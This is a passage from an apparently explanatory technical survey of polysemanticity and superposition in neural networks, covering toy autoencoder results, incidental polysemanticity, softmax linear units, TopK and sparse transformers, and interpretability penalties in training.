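The same paper gives conditions under which each neuron represents exactly one feature, including a neuron for every feature, non-negative activations and a penalty on large activations. A network can be narrower if its features overlap but remain recoverable. But in the theorem, recoverability comes from the task, and the proof assumes that training finds the best possible solution. The theorem doesn't provide a way to make features recoverable when the task doesn't already do so.

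One intervention researchers have tried is making activations sparser, which is meant to lower k, the number of features active at once. With d = 10,000 features, halving k from 20 to 10 reduces k ln(d/k) from 124 to 69. However, the training method controls the number of active neurons rather than active features, so the network could end up with more features in each neuron. If the network needs all 20 features to predict the next token, lowering k would also make its predictions worse.

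Decorrelating the feature directions would lower coherence. In the 1,000-dimensional example, this would at best extend the coherence guarantee from 3 active features to 17, and it would have little effect on typical noise. But nobody knows the feature directions during training. A penalty can act on neurons or weight vectors instead, but decorrelated neurons can still be polysemantic, as in the 45° rotation.

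Sparser weights would limit how many neurons each feature affects. This would give an observer extra information, because most rotations of a sparse set of directions are not sparse. None of the recovery theorems above uses that information, and sparse weights can make coherence worse. If two features each affect four neurons equally and share one of them, the cosine between their directions has magnitude 0.25, compared with at most about 0.18 for random directions in the example.

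Co-occurrence depends mainly on the data, so these changes to the network would do little to reduce it. More varied training text could separate "Christmas" from "December", but it couldn't fully separate "Border Collie" from "dog", because every Border Collie is a dog.

### Whether the conditions hold, and what recovery leaves out

No one has verified the theorems' assumptions for a trained language model. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it is poorly understood whether autoencoders learn directions that allow unique recovery, and their simple encoders may be too weak to find the sparse solutions that the theory covers. Checking the assumptions is also circular, because measuring coherence requires the true directions, and the available estimates come from autoencoders that may fail when coherence is high. Networks trained on synthetic data with known features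 avoid this problem, but their features may not resemble those of language.

Some useful arrangements of features violate the conditions. If the features for the seven days of the week lie in one plane, many different pairs of days can produce any given point in it, so the spark condition fails for two active features. This is harmless when only one day is active at a time.

Even perfect recovery of feature values would not explain what the network computes from them. Shi and colleagues discuss a toy network that Elhage and colleagues trained to output the absolute value of each input, with fewer neurons than separate circuits would need. The features are the inputs, so their values are known exactly, but explaining the outputs still took a neuron-by-neuron analysis. In this network, a feature can raise an unrelated output through one neuron, while a second neuron pushes that output below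 zero and the final ReLU sets the negative result to zero.

Monitoring one named feature requires only that feature's value. Explaining the model's behaviour also requires knowing the connections, and sparser weights are the only one of the three interventions that directly reduces their number.

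## When training produces overlap by need and when by accident

Removing overlap hurts performance only if the overlap was helping the network. In some toy networks, sharing dimensions lets a narrow layer represent more features, which lowers the loss. In others, features share a neuron only because of the random weights at the start of training, even though the layer has more neurons than it needs. Better training could in principle prevent this accidental overlap without hurting performance.

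### Three outcomes for a feature

The toy model of Elhage and colleagues is an autoencoder that compresses d feature values into m dimensions and tries to rebuild them. Each feature is active with probability p, and an active feature takes a random value between 0 and 1. The layer holds h = Wf, and the output is

ReLU(WᵀWf + b),

where b is a list of biases. Training minimises the squared error of each feature multiplied by an importance Iᵢ, which the researchers choose.

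Without the ReLU, the best network with m dimensions represents the m most important features and drops the rest, however rarely the features are active. The ReLU network does the same when features are active all the time. In an experiment with 20 features and 5 dimensions, it began to represent extra features as features became rarer. It first packed the less important ones into opposed pairs, and the most important ones began to overlap only when features became even rarer.

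As in the earlier example of two features in one dimension, dropping a feature causes errors with probability p, while sharing a dimension causes most of its error when both features are active, which has probability p². A negative bias also helps by removing small positive interference.

To map the possible outcomes, Elhage and colleagues gave two features a single dimension. They fixed the importance of one feature at 1, varied the importance I of the other from 0.1 to 10, and varied p from 1 to 0.01. At each setting they trained ten networks and compared the results with three simple arrangements, whose losses follow from the set-up:

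| Arrangement | Weights | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the other feature | (1, 0) | I(p/3 − p²/4) |
| Drop the feature of importance 1 | (0, 1) | p/3 − p²/4 |
| Share the dimension | (1, −1) | (1 + I)p²/6 |

For a dropped feature, the best output is its average value, so the mean squared error is its variance. If two features share a dimension and both are active, each output is off by the smaller of their two values, which gives a mean squared error of 1/6 per feature.

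Sharing has the lowest loss when I lies between 2p/(4 − 5p) and (4 − 5p)/(2p). At p = 0.5, the range is 0.67 to 1.5, so the features must be almost equally important. At p = 0.1, it is 0.06 to 17.5. Outside the range, the network gives the dimension to the more important feature and drops the other. Sharing is never best if p is above 4/7. The best weights jump from one arrangement to another at these boundaries, and the trained networks showed similar jumps.

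*The Persian Rug* (2024) solves the case of many interchangeable features exactly and finds that this model is close to optimal among recently proposed architectures, so its overlap is not a sign of poor training.

### Dimensions as a budget

In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) explain the three outcomes by treating dimensions as a limited resource. The capacity of feature i, Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)², equals Dᵢ, the fraction of a dimension that the feature has to itself. A dropped feature has a capacity of 0, and the capacities of all features add up to at most m.

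At the lowest loss, giving slightly more capacity to any feature that shares dimensions would reduce the loss by the same amount. Otherwise the network could improve by moving capacity from one of these features to another. A feature gets a whole dimension if, all the way up to a capacity of 1, giving it more reduces the loss more than giving the same amount to the sharing features would. The network drops a feature if even its first bit of capacity would reduce the loss less than giving that capacity to the sharing features.

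Features share a dimension when giving one feature more of it has diminishing returns. Suppose one dimension is to be divided between two equally important features. If the first half of the dimension lowers a feature's loss more than the second half does, the total loss is lowest when each feature gets half. If the second half lowers it more, the total loss is lowest when one feature gets the whole dimension.

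Scherlis and colleagues worked this out for a network that has to compute Σ vᵢxᵢ², a weighted sum of squared features, with fewer neurons than features. Here vᵢ is the importance of feature i. Each neuron squares a weighted sum of the inputs, and the network adds up the results. If the features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected loss is

(κ − 1) Σ (‖wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ)², with the second sum over all i ≠ j.

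The first term measures errors in each feature's own contribution, and the second measures interference. The number κ is the kurtosis of a feature, the average of its fourth power. It is high when most of the variation comes from rare, large values, and equals 3 for a normal distribution. As κ rises, interference counts for less relative to the first term.

With the vector lengths at their best values, the benefit of a little more capacity for feature i is

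2 [(κ − 1)vᵢ / ((κ − 3)Cᵢ + 2)]².

If κ is above 3, the marginal benefit of increasing Cᵢ falls as Cᵢ grows, so features can share dimensions. If κ is below 3, the marginal benefit rises, and the best network gives a whole dimension to each of the m most important features and drops the rest. At exactly 3 the marginal benefit is constant, so 3 is the threshold for superposition in this model.

Sparsity raises kurtosis. A feature that is active with probability p, with values drawn uniformly from a range centred on zero, has a kurtosis of 1.8/p, which exceeds the threshold of 3 when p is below 0.6. At p = 0.1 the kurtosis is 18, and features share dimensions if their importance is between 12 and 100 percent of the level at which a feature gets its own dimension. At p = 0.01 the lower limit falls to about 1 percent, so the network drops far fewer features and more of them overlap.

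The exact threshold is specific to this model, but Scherlis and colleagues found the same general pattern numerically with ReLU and with GeLU, a smoother activation function. Fairly common features jumped between having no dimension and having a whole one, while rare features moved gradually through fractions of a dimension.

The two toy models differ in how far the overlap spreads. In the autoencoder, features often form small groups, such as opposed pairs, that don't interfere with other groups, so one can choose axes where each neuron mixes only a few features. In the squaring network, all the overlapping features form one large group, and each neuron mixes many of them. Scherlis and colleagues suggest that the architecture might control the size of these groups. That would confine the overlap rather than remove it, and might be easier, since the rarity and importance of features come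 from the data and the task, and training can't easily change them.

### How chance puts two features on one neuron

Neurons can also mix features when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Lecomte and colleagues, in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, call this incidental polysemanticity, and the blog post *Incidental polysemanticity* works through an example. The example uses an autoencoder like the one above, but with no biases and at least as many hidden neurons as features. Each training input has exactly one active feature. The loss includes an L1 penalty, λ times the sum of the hidden neurons' absolute activations.

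When only feature i is active, with value 1, the hidden activations are the entries of wᵢ. These entries, one per neuron, start small and random, and three forces change them during training. Reconstruction pulls the length of wᵢ towards 1 by enlarging each entry in proportion to its size. The penalty shrinks every nonzero entry at the same rate, whatever its size. Interference pushes wᵢ away from any other feature direction with which it has a positive inner product.

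Leaving interference aside, an entry grows if its absolute value is above

λ / (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)

and shrinks if it is below. As the length of wᵢ approaches 1, this threshold rises and eliminates more entries, until only one neuron represents the feature. The process takes a time of the order of 1/λ. The winner is usually the neuron that happened to have the largest entry at the start.

Two features have their largest initial weights, in magnitude, on the same neuron with probability 1/m, where m is the number of neurons. If those weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and the neuron soon stops representing at least one of them. If the signs are opposite, the output ReLU lets the network recover both features without error, so they stay on the same neuron.

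Each pair therefore ends up sharing a neuron with probability of about 1/(2m). With d features there are about d²/2 pairs, which gives roughly

d²/(4m)

polysemantic neurons. For 256 features, the formula predicts 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256 and 4 in a layer of 4,096. Trained networks in this range of sizes followed the formula closely.

Preventing these accidents by adding neurons takes far more neurons than features. A layer with as many neurons as features doesn't need superposition, but by this formula a layer with 10,000 of each would still have an expected 2,500 polysemantic neurons. Bringing that number down to one would take 25 million neurons. The post proposes an untested alternative that changes the course of training. One could copy a polysemantic neuron, halve the outgoing weights of both copies, add a little noise to their incoming weights and continue training,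 in the hope that each copy keeps one feature.

The L1 penalty lines features up with neurons, but it also keeps training from undoing chance collisions. Without the penalty, nothing in this model would favour the neuron axes, and every neuron would respond to many features. Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the neurons can cause collisions too. This is probably because noise acts like a penalty. Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues report in *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise* that training with random noise adds implicit terms to the loss that make neurons activate sparsely.

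The example favours accidental overlap because no two features are active together, so a shared neuron never causes an error. A commenter on the post predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features were active independently and often enough. The reply was that most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together, but that the effect of co-occurrence still needed measuring.

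It is also not known how much of the polysemanticity in real networks is accidental, or whether anyone could tell from the trained network alone. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that in language models, the inputs that make a neuron look polysemantic may share a word form. A neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about both rivers and money may be detecting the word itself, in which case neither compression nor chance explains the mixture.

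### Choosing a more readable solution

In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) tested whether training could avoid mixing features unnecessarily. They generated 512 features, with an average of 8 active per input, and compressed them into 64 numbers with a fixed random matrix. The network passed these numbers through one layer of ReLU neurons, usually 1,024, and then through a final matrix to produce its output. The input was therefore in superposition, but with 1,024 neurons the hidden layer had two for every feature.

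They used three tasks for which these features are naturally useful:

- recovering the original feature values;
- predicting the result of compressing the same features with a different random matrix;
- recovering the absolute values of features that could be positive or negative.

To score a neuron, they activated each feature alone and divided the neuron's largest response by the sum of its responses to all features. They counted the neuron as monosemantic if this ratio was above 0.999.

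On the recovery task, networks trained with different learning rates (the size of each training step) reached almost the same loss but had very different neurons. At low learning rates, many neurons responded to most of the features. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each, 5 had two, and the other 4 had neurons that were nearly monosemantic. Most of the mixing in the other networks was therefore unnecessary, since a network of the same size performed almost as well without it.

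The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, and the polysemantic ones had positive biases. A negative bias keeps a neuron inactive until its input is fairly strong. This helps because a weak signal for a feature is probably interference from other features in the compressed input.

Jermyn and colleagues used this difference to steer training. They started all the biases near −1, which left every neuron inactive. Inactive ReLU neurons get no gradient and can't learn, so the researchers applied weight decay to the biases, slowly moving them towards zero until neurons began to activate. They turned the decay off for the second half of training so that the final network would minimise the original loss. The resulting networks were highly monosemantic at every learning rate tested, with losses comparable to those of ordinary training. An L1 penalty on activations gave similar results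 at its best setting, but a penalty that was too strong hurt performance, and one that was too weak left more polysemantic neurons.

Even these networks kept a small group of polysemantic neurons. Networks with 32, 64 and 128 input numbers had 33, 65 and 130 of them, respectively. Together these neurons computed a nearly linear function that raised each output slightly in proportion to its apparent strength, because even a weak signal has some chance of being real. Jermyn and colleagues could explain these neurons and the monosemantic ones, but not how the highly polysemantic networks solved the same task.

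Even in this setting, a negative starting bias was not always enough by itself. On the absolute-value task, training also needed slower decay or a high learning rate. Very rare features caused a similar problem, because the biases could return almost to zero before the network learned those features. More monosemantic networks still had lower loss on the absolute-value task, so the only drawback of making them more readable was longer training.

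Monosemantic neurons became less common once an average input had more than about 16 active features, a quarter of the number of input dimensions, and had almost disappeared at about 128. The decline was gradual, without the sharp boundaries of the two-feature autoencoder.

### Extra neurons and their price

When Jermyn and colleagues increased the size of the hidden layer, the loss fell until there were about as many neurons as features and then barely changed, but the number of monosemantic neurons kept rising as the layer grew. If features differed in frequency, that number also kept rising during training long after the loss had levelled off, because the rarest features contribute little to the loss and take the longest to learn. Stopping training when the loss stops improving may therefore produce a less readable network.

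| Number of neurons, with 512 features | Loss with negative starting biases, compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| 16 to 128 | No measurable difference |
| 256 to 512 | Slightly higher |
| More than 512 | Slightly lower |

Jermyn and colleagues conclude that networks can be more monosemantic without performing worse, even when they have fewer neurons than features. That claim is less certain than the result for wide layers, because losses were slightly higher between 256 and 512 neurons. A feedforward layer in a language model probably has fewer neurons than the model has features, so it may resemble the narrow networks more than the wide ones.

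They also tried to reduce the computation that wide layers need by removing most of the connections. They chose at random which connections to keep before training and didn't change them afterward. Even modest sparsity raised the loss so much that a dense layer using the same amount of computation did better. The positions of sparse connections can carry information, but only if training selects them, so choosing at random loses this advantage. The result is therefore evidence against fixed random connections, and it remains open whether learned ones would do better.

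### What sharing is worth

If the layer is too narrow for all the useful features, avoiding overlap means dropping some of them. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, measured the effect of this in a toy autoencoder with up to 10,240 features, some much more common than others. They controlled superposition with weight decay. Ordinary decay shrinks every feature direction a little at each step, so only the common features stay represented. They also reversed the sign of the decay to pull every direction towards length 1, which kept even rare features represented.

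With ordinary decay, the network represented roughly as many features as it had dimensions, which Liu and colleagues call weak superposition. Almost all the loss came from dropped features, so it depended on how often those features appeared. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i, as is roughly true of words in ordinary text. With 10,000 features and 1,000 dimensions, the 9,000 dropped features would account for about 24 percent of all feature activations. Doubling the number of dimensions would lower this to 16 percent and reduce the loss by about 30 percent.

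With the reversed decay, all features were represented and overlapped, and the loss was lower at the same width. The loss was roughly proportional to 1/m, where m is the width, so doubling the width roughly halved it. This follows from the Welch bound, because well-spread directions overlap by about 1/√m and the squared error from interference is proportional to the square of the overlap. The 1/m law held for several frequency distributions, but when common features dominated strongly enough, the loss fell faster than 1/m as width increased.

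Liu and colleagues then looked for the same law in four families of language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and took its direction from the matrix that turns the final vector into next-token probabilities. The average squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/m. They also fitted the models' losses with the formula

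L = C/mᵃ + a constant,

where the constant depends on the model family and the test data and covers whatever loss does not depend on size. The best fit for the exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the toy model's value of 1. From published results for the Chinchilla models, they inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it may look. A vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens can't fit into a few thousand dimensions without overlap, so finding overlap in the output matrix reveals little about features elsewhere in the model. Wider language models also tend to be deeper, so the fitted effect of width includes the benefit of depth. Liu and colleagues argue that the two contributions should be similar in size, but did not measure them separately. They also cite another toy model that predicts a 1/m law without superposition. It treats parameters as many noisy copies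 whose errors average out, though Liu and colleagues think it applies mainly to networks with more parameters than necessary.

Liu and colleagues changed the amount of superposition only in the toy model. The exponent of 0.91 describes how loss varies with size among models that already have overlapping token directions. It doesn't give the loss of a language model of the same size trained to have less overlap. Liu and colleagues propose encouraging superposition instead, so that smaller models can match larger ones.

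## Changing the activation function

Jermyn and colleagues made a toy network easier to interpret by starting its biases low. In a language model, one can also change the activation function so that a feature on a single neuron passes through the layer almost unchanged, while a feature spread over many neurons shrinks. Researchers at Anthropic tried this in 2022 on models with up to 50 billion parameters, but had given up on it by late 2023.

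### Making neurons compete

Many transformers use an activation function called GeLU, which multiplies a neuron's input x by roughly sigmoid(1.7x), a number between 0 and 1. That number depends only on the neuron's own input. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the sigmoid with a softmax over the whole layer and called the result a softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

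SoLU(x) = x * softmax(x), where softmax(x)ᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ).

The star means that each entry of x is multiplied by its own softmax value. These values are positive and add up to 1, so a neuron with a large input leaves less for the others. With four neurons, the function gives:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.8, 0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02) |

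A large activation on one neuron keeps 95 percent of its size, while an activation spread evenly over four neurons keeps only a quarter, however strong it is. For example, (2, 2, 2, 2) has the same vector length as (4, 0, 0, 0), but it shrinks to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Training can therefore increase a feature's effect by moving it onto a single neuron. The last row shows that, as a side effect, two strong neurons roughly halve each other, even if each represents a single feature and both features are present.

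On their own, SoLU models performed like ordinary models 30 to 50 percent smaller, and the gap was wider for larger models. Elhage and colleagues then followed the activation function with a LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. They hoped this would correct the scale of the activations, because a softmax over thousands of neurons can make them very small. For example, if 4,000 other neurons have an input of zero, a neuron needs an input of about 8.3 for its output to be half its input.

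The LayerNorm removed the performance penalty. SoLU models with 10 million to 50 billion parameters now matched ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size. The losses mostly differed by about 0.01, with total losses between 1.6 and 3. SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, but the tests showed no general trend. Training was less than 1 percent slower.

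### What the raters found

Three of the paper's authors then rated neurons from models with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers. At each size they looked at 60 neurons from the SoLU model and 60 from the ordinary one, in random order and without knowing which model a neuron came from. For each neuron they saw about 20 passages in which it was strongly active and had one or two minutes to find a rule. They marked the neuron as interpretable if one rule or category explained at least 80 percent of its strongest activations.

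| Model | Ordinary neurons rated interpretable | SoLU neurons rated interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | About 35% | About 60% |
| 64 layers (50 billion parameters) | 33% | 42% |

With 60 neurons in each group, the difference between two groups has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. A gap of 25 points that recurs at four model sizes is very unlikely to be chance, but the gap in the largest model is about five neurons and could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues did not know why the gain shrank. Neurons in the largest model may represent concepts too sophisticated to recognise in two minutes, or SoLU may work less well at that size.

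Only part of the gain came from SoLU. The raters also looked at 60 neurons from a 16-layer model that had the extra LayerNorm but kept the ordinary activation function, and its score was about halfway between those of the ordinary model and the SoLU model. The gain also depended on how strict the rater was. One rater, who was less willing to ignore weak activations, accepted about 20 percent of ordinary neurons and 60 percent of SoLU neurons. The other two raters accepted about 40 percent of ordinary neurons and 60 percent of SoLU neurons.

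With the new models, the researchers could interpret parts of a transformer that they could not interpret before, especially the first feedforward layer. They found separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and one for numbers that count people. In a one-layer model, they could check their description of a neuron against its weights, because each neuron directly affects the next-token scores. For example, one neuron was active on base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. It raised the scores of random-looking mixed-case tokens and lowered those of common English words, as expected of a base64 neuron.

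OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that GPT-4's descriptions of neurons also received better automated ratings when researchers trained the model under study with different activation functions.

### How features survive in small activations

The LayerNorm that restored performance also undoes much of the suppression. Multiplying all the entries of a vector by the same positive number multiplies their standard deviation by that number too, so LayerNorm gives the same output as before. The denominator of the softmax is the same for every neuron on a given input, and it therefore cancels:

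LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x * exp(x) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)) = LN(x * exp(x)).

A model that used x * exp(x) without computing a softmax would train identically. Only the activations before the LayerNorm, which the raters saw, would be different.

In a layer of eight neurons, the inputs (4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0) have equal length. SoLU shrinks the first to length 3.5 and the second to length 0.9. LayerNorm then gives both a length of 2.8, so the next layer receives the spread-out feature as strongly as the concentrated one.

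An input of 4 produces about 15 times as much output as an input of 2, and LayerNorm divides both outputs by the same number, so it doesn't cancel the effect of the exponential. A feature spread over many neurons therefore stays small when another neuron is strongly active, and returns to full size when none is. Elhage and colleagues suggested that SoLU models have two tiers of features. Features in the first tier line up with neurons and dominate when present, while those in the second are spread over many small activations and have a large effect only when the first tier is inactive.

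The researchers looked for the second tier by comparing texts that activated a neuron weakly with texts that activated it strongly, before and after the LayerNorm. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially in phrases about parts of the body. Unrelated text was much more common among weak activations after the LayerNorm than before it. The test was informal and unblinded, and it covered one neuron in detail, though the researchers had the same impression of other neurons.

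The recovery of performance fits this account, and Elhage and colleagues considered it the first real, though circumstantial, evidence that language models use superposition. On its own it is weak evidence, because LayerNorm can also help training in other ways, including by correcting scale, as they had hoped it would. A more direct test would be to set the small activations to zero and measure how much the loss rises.

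The raters saw only strong activations, so their ratings could miss hidden features. Elhage and colleagues had hoped that a neuron with one meaning when strongly active would usually have one meaning overall. They later added a warning to their paper that further experiments had made them doubt this, at least once researchers optimise for clean strong activations. The rise from 35 to 60 percent therefore describes only each neuron's strong activations. An overseer who read only those could believe that they understood the layer while missing features that the model needs.

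One way to compare two models is to join the early layers of one to the later layers of the other with a trained linear map. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that joining early SoLU layers to later GeLU layers gave a consistently higher loss than the reverse. The paper attributes this to a difference in what the layers can express that ordinary benchmarks do not easily reveal.

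Barez and colleagues conclude that constraining one part of a network may not remove the incentive to compress features. They see this as a reason to constrain the whole network, for example by making its weights sparse.

### Why the next-token loss can favour mixed neurons

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2023) said that the team did not expect an easy solution to superposition and was concentrating on dictionary learning in ordinary models. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) explained in *Towards Monosemanticity* why they had abandoned sparse activations. They had even trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This removed superposition, but individual neurons still responded to several unrelated features.

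A toy example shows how that can happen. Each input contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and that feature determines the next token. The network has a single neuron that is either on or off, and outputs one set of next-token probabilities for each state. The loss is next-token cross-entropy.

- If the neuron does nothing, all four tokens remain equally likely and the loss is ln 4, or 1.39.
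- If it turns on for A alone, the network is certain on a quarter of inputs and has three candidates left on the rest. The loss is ¾ ln 3, or 0.82.
- If it turns on for both A and B, two candidates always remain. The loss is ln 2, or 0.69.

The polysemantic neuron gives the lowest loss, but there is no superposition, because A and B produce the same activation and no decoder could tell them apart. The blog post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* lists other ways neurons can be polysemantic without superposition: rotated features (as in the 45° example), features that the layer represents nonlinearly, and compositional representations that don't consist of features.

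Cross-entropy rewards a neuron for narrowing down the possible next tokens. In this example, a neuron that is on for a share q of inputs lowers the loss by

−q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q),

which is largest when q is one half. A neuron that is on for 1 percent of inputs lowers the loss by only 0.06, so combining several rare features on one neuron pays. If A alone made up half the inputs, a neuron for A alone would be the best choice.

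Squared error, by contrast, favors neither a neuron for A alone nor a neuron for A and B. If the loss were the sum of squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, which is 1 for the right token and 0 for the others, both neurons would give a loss of exactly 0.5. Bricken and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders train on squared error, so this argument does not count against them.

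The counterexample depends on having too few neurons. Keep the four features and the rule that at most one neuron is on at a time, and add neurons:

| Neurons | Lowest loss with one feature per neuron | Lowest loss if some neuron has two or more features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.35 |

With two neurons, the arrangements have the same loss. With three, the network can use one neuron each for A, B and C and represent D by leaving all three inactive, and sharing neurons increases the loss.

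The limit on active neurons helps by preventing two neurons from being on together. Without it, A could turn on both neurons, B only the first, C only the second, and D neither. The loss could then come arbitrarily close to zero with two polysemantic neurons, compared with 0.35 for the monosemantic arrangement.

When neurons are scarce, however, sharing them among features greatly lowers the loss. With 1,000 neurons and 10,000 equally common features, only one of which is active at a time, giving each neuron a single feature would leave 9,000 features indistinguishable from one another, for a loss of 8.2. Dividing the features evenly among the neurons would reduce the loss to 2.3.

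Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture could not produce fully monosemantic language models. Their argument is convincing for layers with fewer neurons than useful features, which probably describes most ordinary feedforward layers. It does not rule out a network whose neurons are mostly monosemantic, or monosemantic neurons in a layer with enough neurons for all the features. Even in such a layer, training could fail to produce monosemantic neurons, as the chance collisions in toy networks show.

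### Later models with sparse activations

Several later models strictly limit the number of active neurons. Like TopK autoencoders, they keep the k largest activations and set the rest to zero. LayerNorm can enlarge a small activation, but no rescaling can recover a feature if all the activations representing it are zero.

Chess allows a partial check on what neurons in such models represent, because the state of the board is known after every move. In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on written records of games. For each property of the board, they found the neuron that best detected it, using a score that penalises both misses and false alarms, and then averaged the scores. Layers with more neurons scored higher, though perhaps partly because there were more neurons to choose from. Replacing GeLU with ReLU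 or TopK usually raised the average further, especially in larger models. The sparsest setting was not always the best, and the researchers found it hard to predict the best one.

Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, applied TopK to the output of whole transformer layers, so that only 64 of 1,024 or 2,048 coordinates were nonzero. They left the last two layers dense and introduced the limit gradually during the first fifth of training. Applying TopK this way gives the residual stream privileged axes, which it normally lacks. One coordinate came to respond to the word "work" in nearly every layer, and raising its value made the model write about work, though not very coherently.

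Their main measure of readability was token entropy, which is low when a neuron's activity concentrates on a few words of the vocabulary. It was between 6 and 7 throughout the sparse layers, compared with about 9.4 in the first layers of ordinary models. But a neuron that responds to few words can still have more than one meaning. A neuron equally active on only two unrelated words has a lower token entropy than one that responds to every word about music. A second measure, based on the similarity between a neuron's preferred words, also fell. Its formula captures how much those similarities vary, not how high they are, so it doesn't show whether a neuron has a single meaning either.

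The sparse models performed clearly worse. In the largest pair, perplexity (the exponential of the loss) rose from 9.33 to 11.63. This is a 0.22 increase in the loss, about twenty times the typical difference between SoLU models and ordinary ones. The sparse model had 24 layers but did worse than an ordinary model of the same width with 8. Accuracy fell from 64 to 33 percent on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and from 37 to 28 percent on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage. Takahashi and colleagues nevertheless describe the sparse model's accuracy on tests like these as competitive.

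Combining the limit with a much wider layer produced better evidence. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained five-layer models on short children's stories and applied TopK only to the neurons of the feedforward layers. Their main model has 8,192 neurons in each of these layers, with at most 8 active on any token. To rate a neuron, they had GPT-4o-mini describe the texts that activated it most, then use the description to predict which of 20 new examples activated it. Half of them did, so guessing would score 0.5.

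| Model | Neurons per layer | Average score for 100 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.61 |
| Ordinary, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.67 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 0.87 |

The comparison at equal width shows that most of the gain comes from the limit on active neurons. The test examples were weighted toward strong activations, so they provide less evidence about weak ones. But they did include texts on which the neuron was inactive, which the SoLU raters rarely saw.

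These models became much more readable even though they were trained on cross-entropy, the loss that favors sharing in the toy example. This may be because children's stories contain few enough features for 8,192 neurons per layer, which would fit the result that sharing stops helping once there are enough neurons. Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that models this small can't represent abstract reasoning or much knowledge of the world, so the result may not carry over to general text.

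Individual predictions also depended on few neurons. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gave "eat" a probability of 0.98. Eleven neurons were enough to keep 95 percent of that probability when all the others were switched off. Switching off only those eleven reduced the probability to a fifth of its original value. For 14 of 15 further prompts, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to keep 95 percent of the probability, and the median was 12.

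Korznikov and colleagues then trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each neuron in the imitation drew most of its activity from about 150 of the original neurons. One imitation neuron responded to words for parts of the body, verbs after "they" and expressions of time. This looks like superposition, but the experiment doesn't show whether it came from compression or from having no limit on active neurons, since ordinary layers scored poorly even at full width.

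The sparse layer also allowed a test of sparse autoencoders, the method Anthropic had turned to. The layer's output is always a sum of at most eight known vectors, which is the structure a sparse autoencoder assumes. Yet an autoencoder's closest match to each vector had an average cosine similarity of only 0.47. A transcoder, a similar network that learns to predict a layer's output from its input, reached 0.71. In this case, building sparsity into the model gave researchers units that the usual tool could not accurately recover.

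The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer as the ordinary model with the same loss. Making an already sparse model sparser took a smaller increase in width. A formula fitted to all 35 models predicts that reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 takes about 2.3 times the width to keep the loss constant. But wider layers also had a larger share of neurons that were almost never active. With 8 active neurons, this share was 3.5 percent at a width of 8,192 and 23 percent at a width of 16,384, even though training regularly reset inactive neurons.

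## Adding a penalty to the training loss

Changing the activation function alters what each layer computes. A penalty leaves the architecture alone and changes what training rewards. Training then minimises

L = L_task + λR,

where L_task is the ordinary loss, R is a number that should be low when the network is readable, and λ sets how much R counts. A change that raises the task loss still lowers the total if λ times the fall in R is larger. If two networks have almost the same task loss, as many of the toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues did, even a small λ favours the one with the lower R.

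Researchers have tried four main kinds of penalty:

| What raises the penalty | Typical formula for R |
|---|---|
| Large total activation (L1) | Σ \|aᵢ\| over all neurons |
| Overlap between directions | Σ (ŵᵢ · ŵⱼ)² over all pairs |
| Different weights in neighbouring neurons on a grid | Σ ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖² over neighbouring neurons |
| Dissimilar inputs that activate the same neuron | 1 − their average similarity |

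Here aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, uᵢ is the list of its weights, and ŵᵢ is a direction scaled to length one.

### Total activation

Before the 45° rotation, a feature with its own neuron produces the activations (1, 0), whose absolute values add up to 1. After the rotation, it produces (0.71, 0.71), and the sum rises to 1.41. An L1 penalty is therefore lower for the aligned arrangement, while a penalty on overlap is zero for both.

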